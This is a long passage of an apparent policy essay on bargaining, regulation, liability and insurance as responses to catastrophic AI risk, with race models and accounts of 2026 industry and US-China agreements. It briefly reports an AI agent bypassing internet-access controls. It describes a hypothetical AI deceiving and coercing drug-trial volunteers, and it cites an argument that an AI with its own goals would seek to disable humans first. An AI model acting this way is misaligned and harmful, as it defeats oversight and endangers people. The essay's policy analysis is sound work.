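This argument is less convincing for AI if the only effective precaution is a long delay. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that very cautious regulation could deny the living cures and other technologies. The interests of the living and the unborn could then diverge sharply, because a sick person would die during a twenty-year delay that would make almost no difference to people in the distant future.

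### When the living would take the gamble

Suppose everyone alive would accept some risk of extinction in return for a longer life, as people can in Jones's model, and could bargain without transaction costs or bluffing. They would agree to the gamble unanimously, and by Coase's standard the deal would be efficient. On the total view it could still be a disaster, because the people who would lose most, those not yet born, had no part in it.

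Replacing the bargain with a vote would not represent the unborn, because regulators, judges and voters are also alive and may want the same cures. A law forbidding anyone to sell the right would protect the unborn better than a market, but only until a living majority repealed it. Calabresi and Melamed thought such a law might suit harms that future generations could not repair. For someone who gives no weight to lives that might never begin, the absence of the unborn adds no objection to a bargain over extinction. The problems of price, free riding and holdouts would remain, because they arise even among the living.

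## Bargains among developers and governments

Eight billion people cannot bargain with a developer, but six companies can meet in one room, and the presidents of the United States and China met three times in 2026. A small group avoids most transaction costs, and each member can see that its own refusal matters. However, a bargain accounts only for harm to the parties and the people they represent, so everyone else's share of the risk remains unpriced.

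### How much of the harm each group would count

If the leading AI laboratories together employ 50,000 people, their staff make up about 0.0006% of the people at risk. The table applies the earlier average of $1 million a life to a safeguard that removes a 0.01% chance of extinction.

| Who bargains | People | Share of humanity | What the safeguard is worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 50,000 | 0.0006% | $5 million |
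| United States | 340 million | 4% | $34 billion |
| United States and China | 1.75 billion | 22% | $175 billion |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 100% | $800 billion |

The first row slightly understates what the companies would lose. Their staff are well paid, and at the American figure of $10 million a life the safeguard is worth $50 million to them. Shareholders would also lose everything, so if the companies are together worth $3 trillion, a 0.01% risk costs them another $300 million. That brings the total to $350 million, or 0.04% of what the safeguard is worth to the world. Companies that counted only their own losses would reject a safeguard costing $1 billion.

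### Letting AI companies agree to slow down

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that when people of the same trade meet, the conversation ends in "a conspiracy against the public". Some people who normally favour free markets would like AI companies to conspire in this way. They argue that a company that slows down alone just loses ground to its rivals, and an engineer who resigns in protest is just replaced. Even if everyone in the industry would give up a lot of money to lower the risk, competition would keep them racing. A cartel could slow the whole industry at once. Governments forbid cartels because they usually raise prices and reduce innovation, but here slower innovation is the aim.

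The argument is strongest for precautions that cost a company too much only because its rivals skip them. Suppose three months of extra testing would save a company 50 in expected losses from accidents. If it delays alone, its customers leave and the delay costs 100. If every company delays, few customers have anywhere else to go and the delay costs 30. No company will do the testing alone, but each gains 20 if they all do it, so self-interest is enough for them to agree. But such a pact would cover only precautions that cost each company less than the 50 it saves, and the public's stake in the testing may be thousands of times larger. Customers, who never agreed to the pact, would also pay for part of the testing through higher prices.

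American antitrust law is an obstacle to bargains among AI developers. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts generally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable. A safety motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding among themselves because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies may still lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The government can also sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

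A legal cartel would still have to stop its members from cheating. Once the others have delayed their releases, a company that releases on schedule takes their customers, and higher cartel prices make this more profitable. An antitrust exemption helps a little because it could let courts enforce the cartel's contract, but a developer in another country could ignore the contract. A few companies with a legal monopoly on the most capable AI systems might also become too powerful for any government to control.

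### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

It seems natural to expect that a big enough danger would slow the racers down without any contract. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a model in which it does not. The players are two states, though the paper extends the main result to any number of players, including companies. Each can release an advanced AI system first or let its rival do so. The winner takes a prize *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. Building it costs *I*. The two payoffs are

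going first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

going second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term (1 − π)*D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. For example, the prize might be 100, the chance of safety 80% and the building cost 10, with nothing for the loser.

| | Disaster costs 600 | Disaster costs 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Go first | −50 | −1,130 |
| Let the rival go first | −120 | −1,200 |
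| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |
| Neither releases | 0 | 0 |

Each player expects the system it releases to harm it, but releases it anyway because coming second would be worse. A disaster ten times as large would not change this decision. The paper calls the range of cases where players release a system despite expecting harm the "suicide region", and this range grows as the disaster gets bigger.

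A player who believes that its system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If the rival's system has a 30% chance of disaster instead of 20%, going first reduces the player's expected loss by 10% of 600, or 60, so the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 130. In this version the size of the disaster affects the decision, and a larger one makes both sides more eager to go first. This is a problem for a pact among developers, because several of them have justified their work by saying that less careful people would otherwise get there first.

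The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. This conclusion assumes that the rival is going ahead anyway. The last row of the table shows that if a player is sure its rival will wait, it chooses between 0 and −50, so it will wait too. The paper cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the decision before a race begins, in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. When the potential disaster is large, trust between the players might therefore be enough to sustain a pact.

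A pact to wait is harder to sustain when the disaster is smaller. If the disaster costs 300, the side that goes first gains 80 − 60 − 10 = 10 and the other loses 60. Both would be better off with a pact to wait, since each gives up a gain of 10 and escapes a loss of 60. But each would gain 10 by breaking the pact, even if it fully trusted the other to keep it.

The paper proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. The first is a deposit that a player forfeits if it releases a system without an independent safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentives would take a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster, or 1,200 in the first column. The paper concedes that nobody could post such a sum, but smaller deposits would still help. The second is a "windfall clause" that shares the prize. Under the paper's formula, the loser should receive 48% of the prize in the first column. Going first would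 then bring about 32 before counting the disaster and going second about 38, so neither side would be in a hurry.

### Pacts that leave some firms out

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies a pact among only some of the firms in an industry, though its subject is automation rather than catastrophe. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the people it lays off buy less from every firm. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes, so all of them automate more than is good even for their own profits.

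If eight of the ten firms choose their level of automation jointly, they take account of 80% of the lost sales but ignore the 20% that falls on the two outsiders, so they still automate too much. In general, a coalition of *M* firms out of *N* ignores a share 1 − *M*/*N* of the harm, and the problem disappears only when every firm joins. In this model, the two outsiders automate as much as they would have without the agreement. Outsiders in an AI race could make things worse by speeding up to win the customers that the coalition gives up.

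Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, because each firm gains by automating whatever the others do. A defender of Coase would answer that this rules out only unenforceable promises. If all ten firms could sign a contract and a court could see who broke it, they would all gain by signing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not think such a contract is possible, partly because firms cannot observe how far a rival has automated, and partly because penalties cannot easily make a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI go back.

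The two problems differ in who bears the harm, and that matters more than their similarity. In the automation model, the firms themselves lose the sales, so a pact among all of them would restore their profits. Even if every AI developer joined a pact and kept to it, the pact would leave out 99.9994% of the people at risk.

### What the companies promised in 2026

Developers did make several promises about restraint in 2026. Few of them were bargains in Coase's sense, as the table shows.

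| | What the companies gave | What they got in return | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February | Less than before: it withdrew a promise to pause | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Nobody outside the company |
| Amodei's proposal and Altman's reply, September | Access for outside evaluators | Each other's matching promise | Nobody |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No payment, and perhaps less pressure for binding rules | No court |

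Anthropic had earlier promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise benefited the public without requiring anything from rivals in exchange, and keeping it meant a greater competitive sacrifice as they caught up. The new condition is close to what the race model predicts, since a company with a long lead can wait without being overtaken.

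In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. This comes closer to an exchange, but evaluators only provide information about risk and do not reduce it by themselves. The second step would require a price because somebody would have to give up sales, and neither promise covered it. ETV Bharat (September 2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the head of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

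On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). The public is not a party to the accord and gave nothing for it, so the public has no claim if a company falls short.

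The most costly restraint of the year was probably OpenAI's, and it didn't come from a bargain either. After one of its agents bypassed controls on internet access on 20 September, the company said it would pause training and much other work on its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). A developer will stop for a danger to itself because it already takes that part of the harm into account.

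### Two governments with the power to tax

The United States and China together represent a little over a fifth of humanity, and a deal between them would need only two parties to agree. Each can tax its citizens, which prevents free-riding at home. By the earlier figures, the two should be willing to spend up to $175 billion on a safeguard that removes a 0.01% risk, about 35,000 times what it is worth to the laboratories' staff.

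The two governments would still turn down a safeguard that costs $300 billion and is worth $800 billion to the world, unless other countries contributed. The table also assumes that a government values every citizen's life at the full figure, which governments do not always do. Each government also wants power over the other, which it can gain only at the other's expense. They are still the best small group available, and there is a precedent for paying a rival power to reduce a catastrophic risk.

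### Buying Russian uranium

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had a large stock of highly enriched uranium from warheads it no longer wanted, and it was short of money to guard it. A thief with a few dozen kilograms might have been able to make a bomb. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of the uranium over 20 years for an estimated $12 billion, with Russia first diluting it into fuel for power stations. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. The American government put the total at the equivalent of 20,000 warheads, or about $600,000 a warhead at the estimated price.

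Both sides knew that Russia owned the uranium and that Americans who feared it had no claim to it, so the side that wanted safety had to pay. Ownership had not been quite clear at first, because some of the warheads had been in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine gave up its warheads under a 1994 agreement that promised it nuclear fuel in return.

The uranium was also easy to check, because inspectors can weigh it and measure how enriched it is. American monitors visited the Russian plants that diluted it, and Russian monitors could check what happened to the fuel in America. Russia was paid as it delivered, so neither side had to trust the other with more than a small part of the total.

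The purchase had a further advantage that a deal over AI would lack. American power companies wanted the fuel and paid for it, so most of the money did not have to come from taxes or donations. For years the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of the country's electricity, and a lower risk of nuclear terrorism was a by-product of the sales.

Even so, a dispute over payment for part of the uranium disrupted deliveries in 1998, and Congress provided $325 million to help settle it. Russia also sold only what it could spare and kept thousands of warheads and the means to make more, whereas an AI developer or a government would have to sell something it wants to keep.

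### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a safety channel on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a formal dialogue would meet by November. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would let the two countries exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and give them a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

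After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a CNBC interview in which he said competition between the countries would not affect this. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

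| | Uranium purchase | AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | Uranium for money | Testing methods, warnings and a spoken assurance about military decisions |
| Price | About $12 billion | None |
| How each side checks | Instruments, visits and the delivered fuel | Neither government has said |
| What happens after a breach | Deliveries or payments stop | Neither government has said |

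TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A commander who glances at a machine's recommendation for two seconds before approving it might satisfy the agreement's wording. The agreement doesn't limit how capable a system either country may build, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead.

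The United States controls advanced chips that Chinese companies have wanted, and it could offer more of them in return for inspections or a limit on training. It has been tightening access instead. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. The chips may also be becoming less useful in bargaining. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was building its own industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gave the G20 summit in Miami in December as the presidents' next expected meeting, and quoted a consultant who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

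### Checking a promise not to build

A uranium sale involves a physical delivery, but a country's promise not to train a model can only be checked by looking for violations. Inspectors could count the chips in a known data centre, and a very large training run uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. They would have much more trouble detecting a better algorithm, a copy of a finished model or many smaller runs in separate buildings. A pause is also easier to reverse than the dilution of uranium, which must be enriched again before it can be used in a bomb. A laboratory that pauses keeps its engineers, chips and code, so it can resume training quickly.

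The race model gives a rough estimate of the value of inspections. When the disaster costs 300, a country that is sure its rival is waiting gains only 10 by breaking the pact, so a deposit of a little over 10 in a neutral bank would deter it. A country that thinks its rival is about to break the pact expects 10 from breaking it too and −60 from keeping it, so the deposit would have to exceed 70. Good inspections would cut the necessary deposit to about a seventh by assuring each country that its rival is waiting.

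*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that monitoring calms an AI race between countries while both sides are far from a finished system, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring can have the opposite effect, because a country that learns its rival is months from success may rush out an unsafe system before it loses for good. The paper therefore pairs monitoring with a promise to share the prize.

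### Promises that no court can enforce

That promise may also be unenforceable. If a country that agreed to hand over 48% of the proceeds wins, and winning gives it the power that the model assumes, nobody can make it pay. The rival knows this before the race begins.

Krier attributes to Daron Acemoglu the point that no outside party enforces contracts with a sovereign. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains how this can stop rulers and their opponents from reaching the bargain that Coase's argument would predict, in which they agree on whatever policy creates the most wealth and divide the gains. For instance, a king who blocks railways because they would strengthen his enemies could let them build the railways in return for a pension. But his enemies can stop paying once he has lost his power, and he can take the railways if he keeps it. Both sides may therefore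 prefer to stay poorer without the railways. Similarly, a country that is ahead in AI has little reason to give up its lead for a promise, and a country that is behind has little reason to accept one.

Governments keep many agreements despite this, because they expect to need each other again. The uranium deal lasted 20 years through several changes of government in both countries. Cheating on one shipment would have gained either side little and put the rest at risk. This incentive depends on both sides expecting further exchanges. It should therefore work for sharing test methods, or for inspected limits that the two sides renew every few months. It should fail when one more step would decide the contest permanently.

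Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the same idea to bargains with AI systems themselves. They argue that under present law, humans and an AI with its own goals would each do best to disable the other first, since the company that owns the AI can switch it off at will. A peace treaty between them would not help, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein would instead give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, much as corporations can. People might then trade computing power for, say, a cancer treatment, and after many small trades each side would have more to lose than gain from a fight. Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights would not prevent every conflict. The plan requires humans to keep having something an AI wants to buy, which they expect to last longer than many people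 think. It also needs courts that the AI cannot overpower, so it has the same limit as a treaty between states.

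## Choosing another method when no bargain can be made

Governments may never reach an agreement that limits AI risk, and a deal between two of them would leave out most of the people exposed. Each state could regulate on its own instead, but Coase did not think the failure of bargaining was enough to justify regulation. In his 1960 article, he criticised economists for comparing the existing market with an ideal government policy. He wanted them to compare feasible arrangements, including doing nothing, and to count the costs of each. Regulators cost money, make mistakes and come under political pressure, so regulation can leave people worse off than tolerating the harm.

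The main alternatives to a bargain over AI risk are a fee on risky training, liability after harm, compulsory insurance, and direct rules or a ban. None of them requires everyone's consent, so no single holdout can block them. They are less effective against the other problems that defeat a bargain.

### A fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of models above a certain size pay the government a fee for every training run. In return, the government would act as insurer of last resort, covering disasters that private insurers won't. He wants to improve on the American scheme for nuclear power, which charged each plant a fee proportional to its maximum output. An operator could lower that fee only by designing a smaller plant, so the fee gave it no reason to run the plant more carefully.

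Trout's fee would depend on the estimated risk. Officials would judge how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, he uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks each expert to answer a question and predict how the others will answer. It pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40% of experts say a certain run is dangerous but the group had predicted 25%, those who said "dangerous" earn a bonus. People who hold a view usually expect more agreement with it than others do, so each expert should expect to earn the bonus by giving her true opinion.

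A developer has a reason to understate the risk. Trout would either make the rewards for honesty very large or ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. But if its answers affect only its rivals' fees, the developer gains by exaggerating the risk, so Trout would survey mostly independent experts. He also warns that the method does not work if respondents have just seen a similar survey, because their predictions must come from their own knowledge. The AI Impacts survey is already public and asks a closely related question.

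Honest experts can still be wrong and would still disagree, but a fee handles disagreement better than a contract does. Suppose a developer can afford $10 billion for one run. At the earlier average of $1 million a life, that covers a one in 800,000 chance of killing everyone. Above that risk, a correctly priced fee has the same effect as a ban, so it stops the run whether officials put the risk at 0.01% or 10%. They only have to decide whether the risk is above one in 800,000, and the developer doesn't have to agree with them.

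Trout recommends tying the fee to the amount of computation used in a training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His sample survey question is how likely a model trained with a given amount of computation is to cause a disaster. If that were the only question, developers could lower their fees only by training smaller models, which is the flaw he finds in the nuclear scheme. To avoid this, the survey would also have to describe each developer's safeguards.

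Trout admits in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against existential risk. Like the private insurer of extinction described earlier, a government that charged too little would never face a claim, so it has no financial reason to get the price right. Trout acknowledges that the "insurance" for this risk is really a tax. Its accuracy depends on officials who care about setting it correctly.

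The fee removes free riding among the public, because developers have to pay it. It does not remove free riding on safety research, which every developer can use once one has paid for it. Trout would spend the revenue on matching grants that grow with the number of backers. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions, then squares the total to set the project's funding. If one company gives a project $100 million, the state adds nothing. If four companies give $25 million each, the state adds $300 million. A company that posed as four backers would also collect that $300 million, so the state would have to check who was behind each contribution.

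### Payments that wait for the outcome

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, object that an ordinary tax requires officials to know the size of the harm in advance. They would settle payments afterwards, when everyone can see what happened. Each firm's payment is

(its own action − the average action) × a price that depends on the outcome.

Suppose three firms spend 10, 20 and 30 on protection against hackers. The price for each unit of spending above or below the average is 1 in a quiet year and 3 in a year of serious attacks. After a bad year, the firm that spent 10 pays 30, the firm that spent 30 receives 30, and the middle firm pays nothing. The payments always add up to zero. A firm that expects a bad year has a reason to spend more, so it can act on its private knowledge without an official having to collect it.

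Andrei and Garlappi prove that in their model these payments achieve the best result possible when information stays scattered, and do better than any tax or cap fixed in advance. They call the payments "Coasean transfers" because they copy the price that a perfect market in the harm would reach. A regulator imposes the payments without any bargaining, so holdouts and free riders cannot prevent them.

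The scheme fails if the disaster is human extinction. Suppose the regulator charges a developer 1,000 for each unit of risky training above the average if a disaster happens, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the developer expects to pay 10 per unit, which makes it careful. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody collects the 1,000, so the developer expects to pay nothing. The regulator could restore the incentive by charging about 10 per unit in every year without a disaster, but to choose that figure it would need to know that the risk was 1%. It would then be setting an ordinary tax and would gain nothing by waiting for the outcome.

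Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about the size of the risk, since they are almost as likely under a 1% risk as under a 0.01% one. Andrei and Garlappi assume an outcome that everyone can verify and a very large number of firms, and take no position on cases with few firms or outcomes that a contract cannot cover. The regulator also has to know how much each firm's action changes the outcome, which nobody has measured for AI.

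The scheme looks more promising for damage that people survive and can measure, such as losses from AI-assisted hacking. Andrei and Garlappi's own AI example involves even milder harm. Firms overspend on AI to take customers from one another, and under the scheme the heavy spenders pay the light spenders.

### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would also use survivable events, but through the courts. He says on AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that liability is attractive because people usually make sensible choices when they bear both the costs and the benefits. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause, they could decide for themselves which precautions were worth buying.

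That incentive fails once a company is judgment-proof. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust its insurance.

His remedy is to charge for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an AI system running a trial of a dangerous drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The accident shows that the developer released a system that would not do what people wanted, and such a system might have done something far worse. The court would therefore add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's own loss, equal to

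*N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate. *CP* is this victim's loss, and *CT* is the total expected loss of everyone who could sue. *EP* measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *EA* is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

If the system had a one in a million chance of killing everyone and each life is valued at $1 million, *N* is $8 billion. Suppose the patients lost $40 million in total and one of them lost $2 million. If preventing her injury would have reduced the larger risk by an average amount, she receives 5% of $8 billion, or $400 million. If it would have reduced that risk by only a fifth as much, she receives $80 million.

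The definition of *CT* can greatly change the award. Suppose the drug-trial accident had only a 10% chance of happening. A developer that pays $8 billion only if the accident happens expects to pay $0.8 billion. To make the developer expect to pay the full $8 billion, the court has to divide by the loss expected beforehand ($4 million), which raises the total award to $80 billion. Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but then suggests that a court could estimate the harm the system actually did, which would undercharge developers whenever a warning accident was unlikely. Larger awards, however, soon exceed what the company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion, with a 10% chance of a warning accident, can expect to pay at most $100 billion, enough to cover an extinction risk of one in 80,000.

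Juries would have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that outside evaluators assess how likely a system is to be capable of a particular catastrophe, and how likely it would be to cause one if it were capable. They would multiply the two probabilities for each scenario and add up the results. The total would be a minimum because they will have missed some scenarios. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system.

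Trout objects that courts might find that such awards violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's own loss would be acceptable, and the patient in the example would receive 200 times her loss. Trout also thinks that smaller accidents linked to the larger risk may be hard to find, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that developers might see spending on lawyers as a better investment than spending on safety.

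Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the method fails if a catastrophe is unlikely to give any warning, and that liability leaves safety research a public good. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agrees that developers might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He would respond by weighting *EP* heavily, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose causes could also produce a catastrophe. But if a developer prevents the small accidents altogether, no victim sues and the formula never applies.

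Even when the method works, only the people injured in the small accident receive money. Everyone else was exposed to the larger risk too, but their only benefit is that the developer takes more care.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can also reduce harm, if insurers inspect the companies they cover and charge careless ones more. But insured companies have less to lose from an accident, which makes them less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, examines when inspection and pricing outweigh that effect. (He now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the study.) He finds that insurance is most promising for rare, large accidents that harm bystanders, who, unlike customers, can't leave an unsafe company.

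The nuclear industry provides his best evidence. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Car insurers have jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, something millions of drivers could never have organised themselves. Insurers can solve part of the free-rider problem in safety research because a few companies that cover a whole industry gain from preventing accidents anywhere in it.

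Trout argues that a broad requirement for AI companies to carry about $100 million of insurance each, with exclusions allowed, would change little. Insurers would exclude the worst risks, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He prefers requiring the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an outside insurer. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects none to offer much more than $500 million voluntarily. Governments would therefore have to encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer, or force existing insurers to share the risk.

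A $2 billion policy priced at 10% of the sum insured would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the nearly $70 billion a year that OpenAI was reported to be taking in by September 2026. A premium of that size would hardly slow the company down, so most of the benefit would have to come from inspections and shared research. Both depend on insurers knowing what to look for. Trout finds that insurers have priced recognised dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well but were completely unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he notes governments didn't foresee either.

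He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, which would compensate for 20,000 deaths at $1 million each. Extinction is uninsurable, so the scheme protects against it only if precautions against smaller disasters also make extinction less likely. Weil's punitive damages depend on much the same condition.

Insurance also needs strong liability, because a company that cannot be sued has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised the draft for suggesting that insurance could work alone. If courts hold companies responsible only when they fall below the industry's usual standards, an insurer that covers the whole industry saves money by keeping those standards low. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, removes that incentive. Weil's current plan, as Harvard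 College (2026) describes it, combines strict liability with punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Two other proposals would raise the limit on cover. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a rule that would make the leading AI companies jointly pay any catastrophic damages that one of them could not. If a disaster cost $500 billion and the company responsible had $100 billion, its rivals would owe the other $400 billion. The companies would therefore have a strong reason to monitor each other. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests selling the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes. Neither proposal would work after a disaster that left nobody to pay or collect.

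### Rules and prohibitions

A rule can require a safeguard or forbid a training run without anyone setting a price. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, gives reasons why such rules suit AI better than lawsuits do. The harms tend to be widespread, victims struggle to prove what caused them, and some are still only risks. But she points out that regulating a risk means choosing to go ahead with the technology instead of taking a more precautionary approach, and that this kind of regulation brings problems already known from other fields.

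Officials who do not know the exact costs can set a price on risk and let developers decide how much to impose, or cap the risk and accept whatever cost results. Andrei and Garlappi restate the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 rule for choosing between the two. A price is safer when the cost of extra precaution rises more steeply than the harm it prevents, and a cap is safer when the harm rises more steeply.

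For small risks, each extra 0.01% chance of extinction adds about the same harm, $0.8 trillion, which favours a fee. A ban is favoured for large risks, because the harm rises very steeply until no sum would compensate the American in the earlier calculation. A ban also protects against officials setting the fee too low. If they charged a hundredth of the right fee for a 0.01% risk, a rich developer would pay the $8 billion and start the run.

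Still, a ban on "dangerous" training requires someone to judge which runs are dangerous. Legislators could avoid that judgement by banning every run above a set amount of computation, which inspectors can measure more easily than danger. The ban would then forbid some harmless large runs and allow some dangerous small ones, and legislators would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

The table compares the methods with the four failures that stop a bargain.

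| Method | Holdouts | Free riding | Absent parties | Unpriced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on training runs | Avoided | Avoided within a country | Count only if officials include them | Officials must estimate it |
| Payments after the outcome | Avoided | Avoided among the firms | Count only if officials include them | Remains for extinction |
| Punitive damages | Avoided | Remains for safety research | Count only if juries include them | Juries must estimate it |
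| Compulsory insurance | Avoided | Partly avoided, through shared research | Mostly left out | Remains above about $20 billion |
| Rules or a ban | Avoided | Avoided within a country | Count only if legislators include them | No price, but someone must set a limit |

### How good a regulator has to be

Regulators do not know the price of AI risk any better than bargainers do, and most of the relevant experts work for the developers. How much this matters depends on the alternatives. Suppose each training run is worth 100 to a developer and its customers. An ordinary run causes an expected harm of 20 and a dangerous one 500, and nobody can be sure which runs are dangerous. A regulator tests each run at a cost of 5 and allows those it judges ordinary. The table gives the average gain per run.

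| Arrangement | A quarter of runs are dangerous | One run in 20 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect bargain | 60 | 76 |
| No controls | −40 | 56 |
| Ban on all runs | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator that is right 80% of the time | 23 | 52 |
| Regulator that is right 60% of the time | −9 | 33 |

The better regulator falls far short of a perfect bargain in both columns, but that bargain isn't available. When a quarter of runs are dangerous, the better regulator beats every other available option, while the other regulator is worse than a ban. When only one run in 20 is dangerous, leaving developers alone is best, as Coase thought it sometimes would be. But if a dangerous run does 5,000 of harm instead of 500, leaving developers alone loses 169 per run, while using the better regulator gains about 7.

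Developers may also capture the regulator, getting it to serve their interests. A company with billions at stake will hire lobbyists and former officials. An ordinary citizen has almost no reason to read the regulator's reports, since her own effort will not change its decisions, so the public's free-rider problem reappears in politics. Trout's survey gives developers a formal role in setting their own industry's fees. A fee also gives the treasury income from each permitted run. A simple ban is harder to weaken unnoticed than a fee that officials recalculate every year, but it does the most damage if the danger turns out to be small.

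A strict fee or liability rule may drive developers abroad, where judgments may be hard to enforce, as in the earlier example of Nigeria. Weil proposes treaties under which each country enforces the other's judgments, but these again require governments to agree. Even without lobbying, a national regulator may set its fee too low, since an American fee that counted only harm to Americans would cover about 4% of the total. Harm to people not yet born would count only as much as present voters chose.

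The government may also be taking the risk itself. Weil warns that liability has little effect on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and whose officials respond more to politics than to money. If a government took over the leading laboratories, a fee on training runs would become a payment from one department to another.
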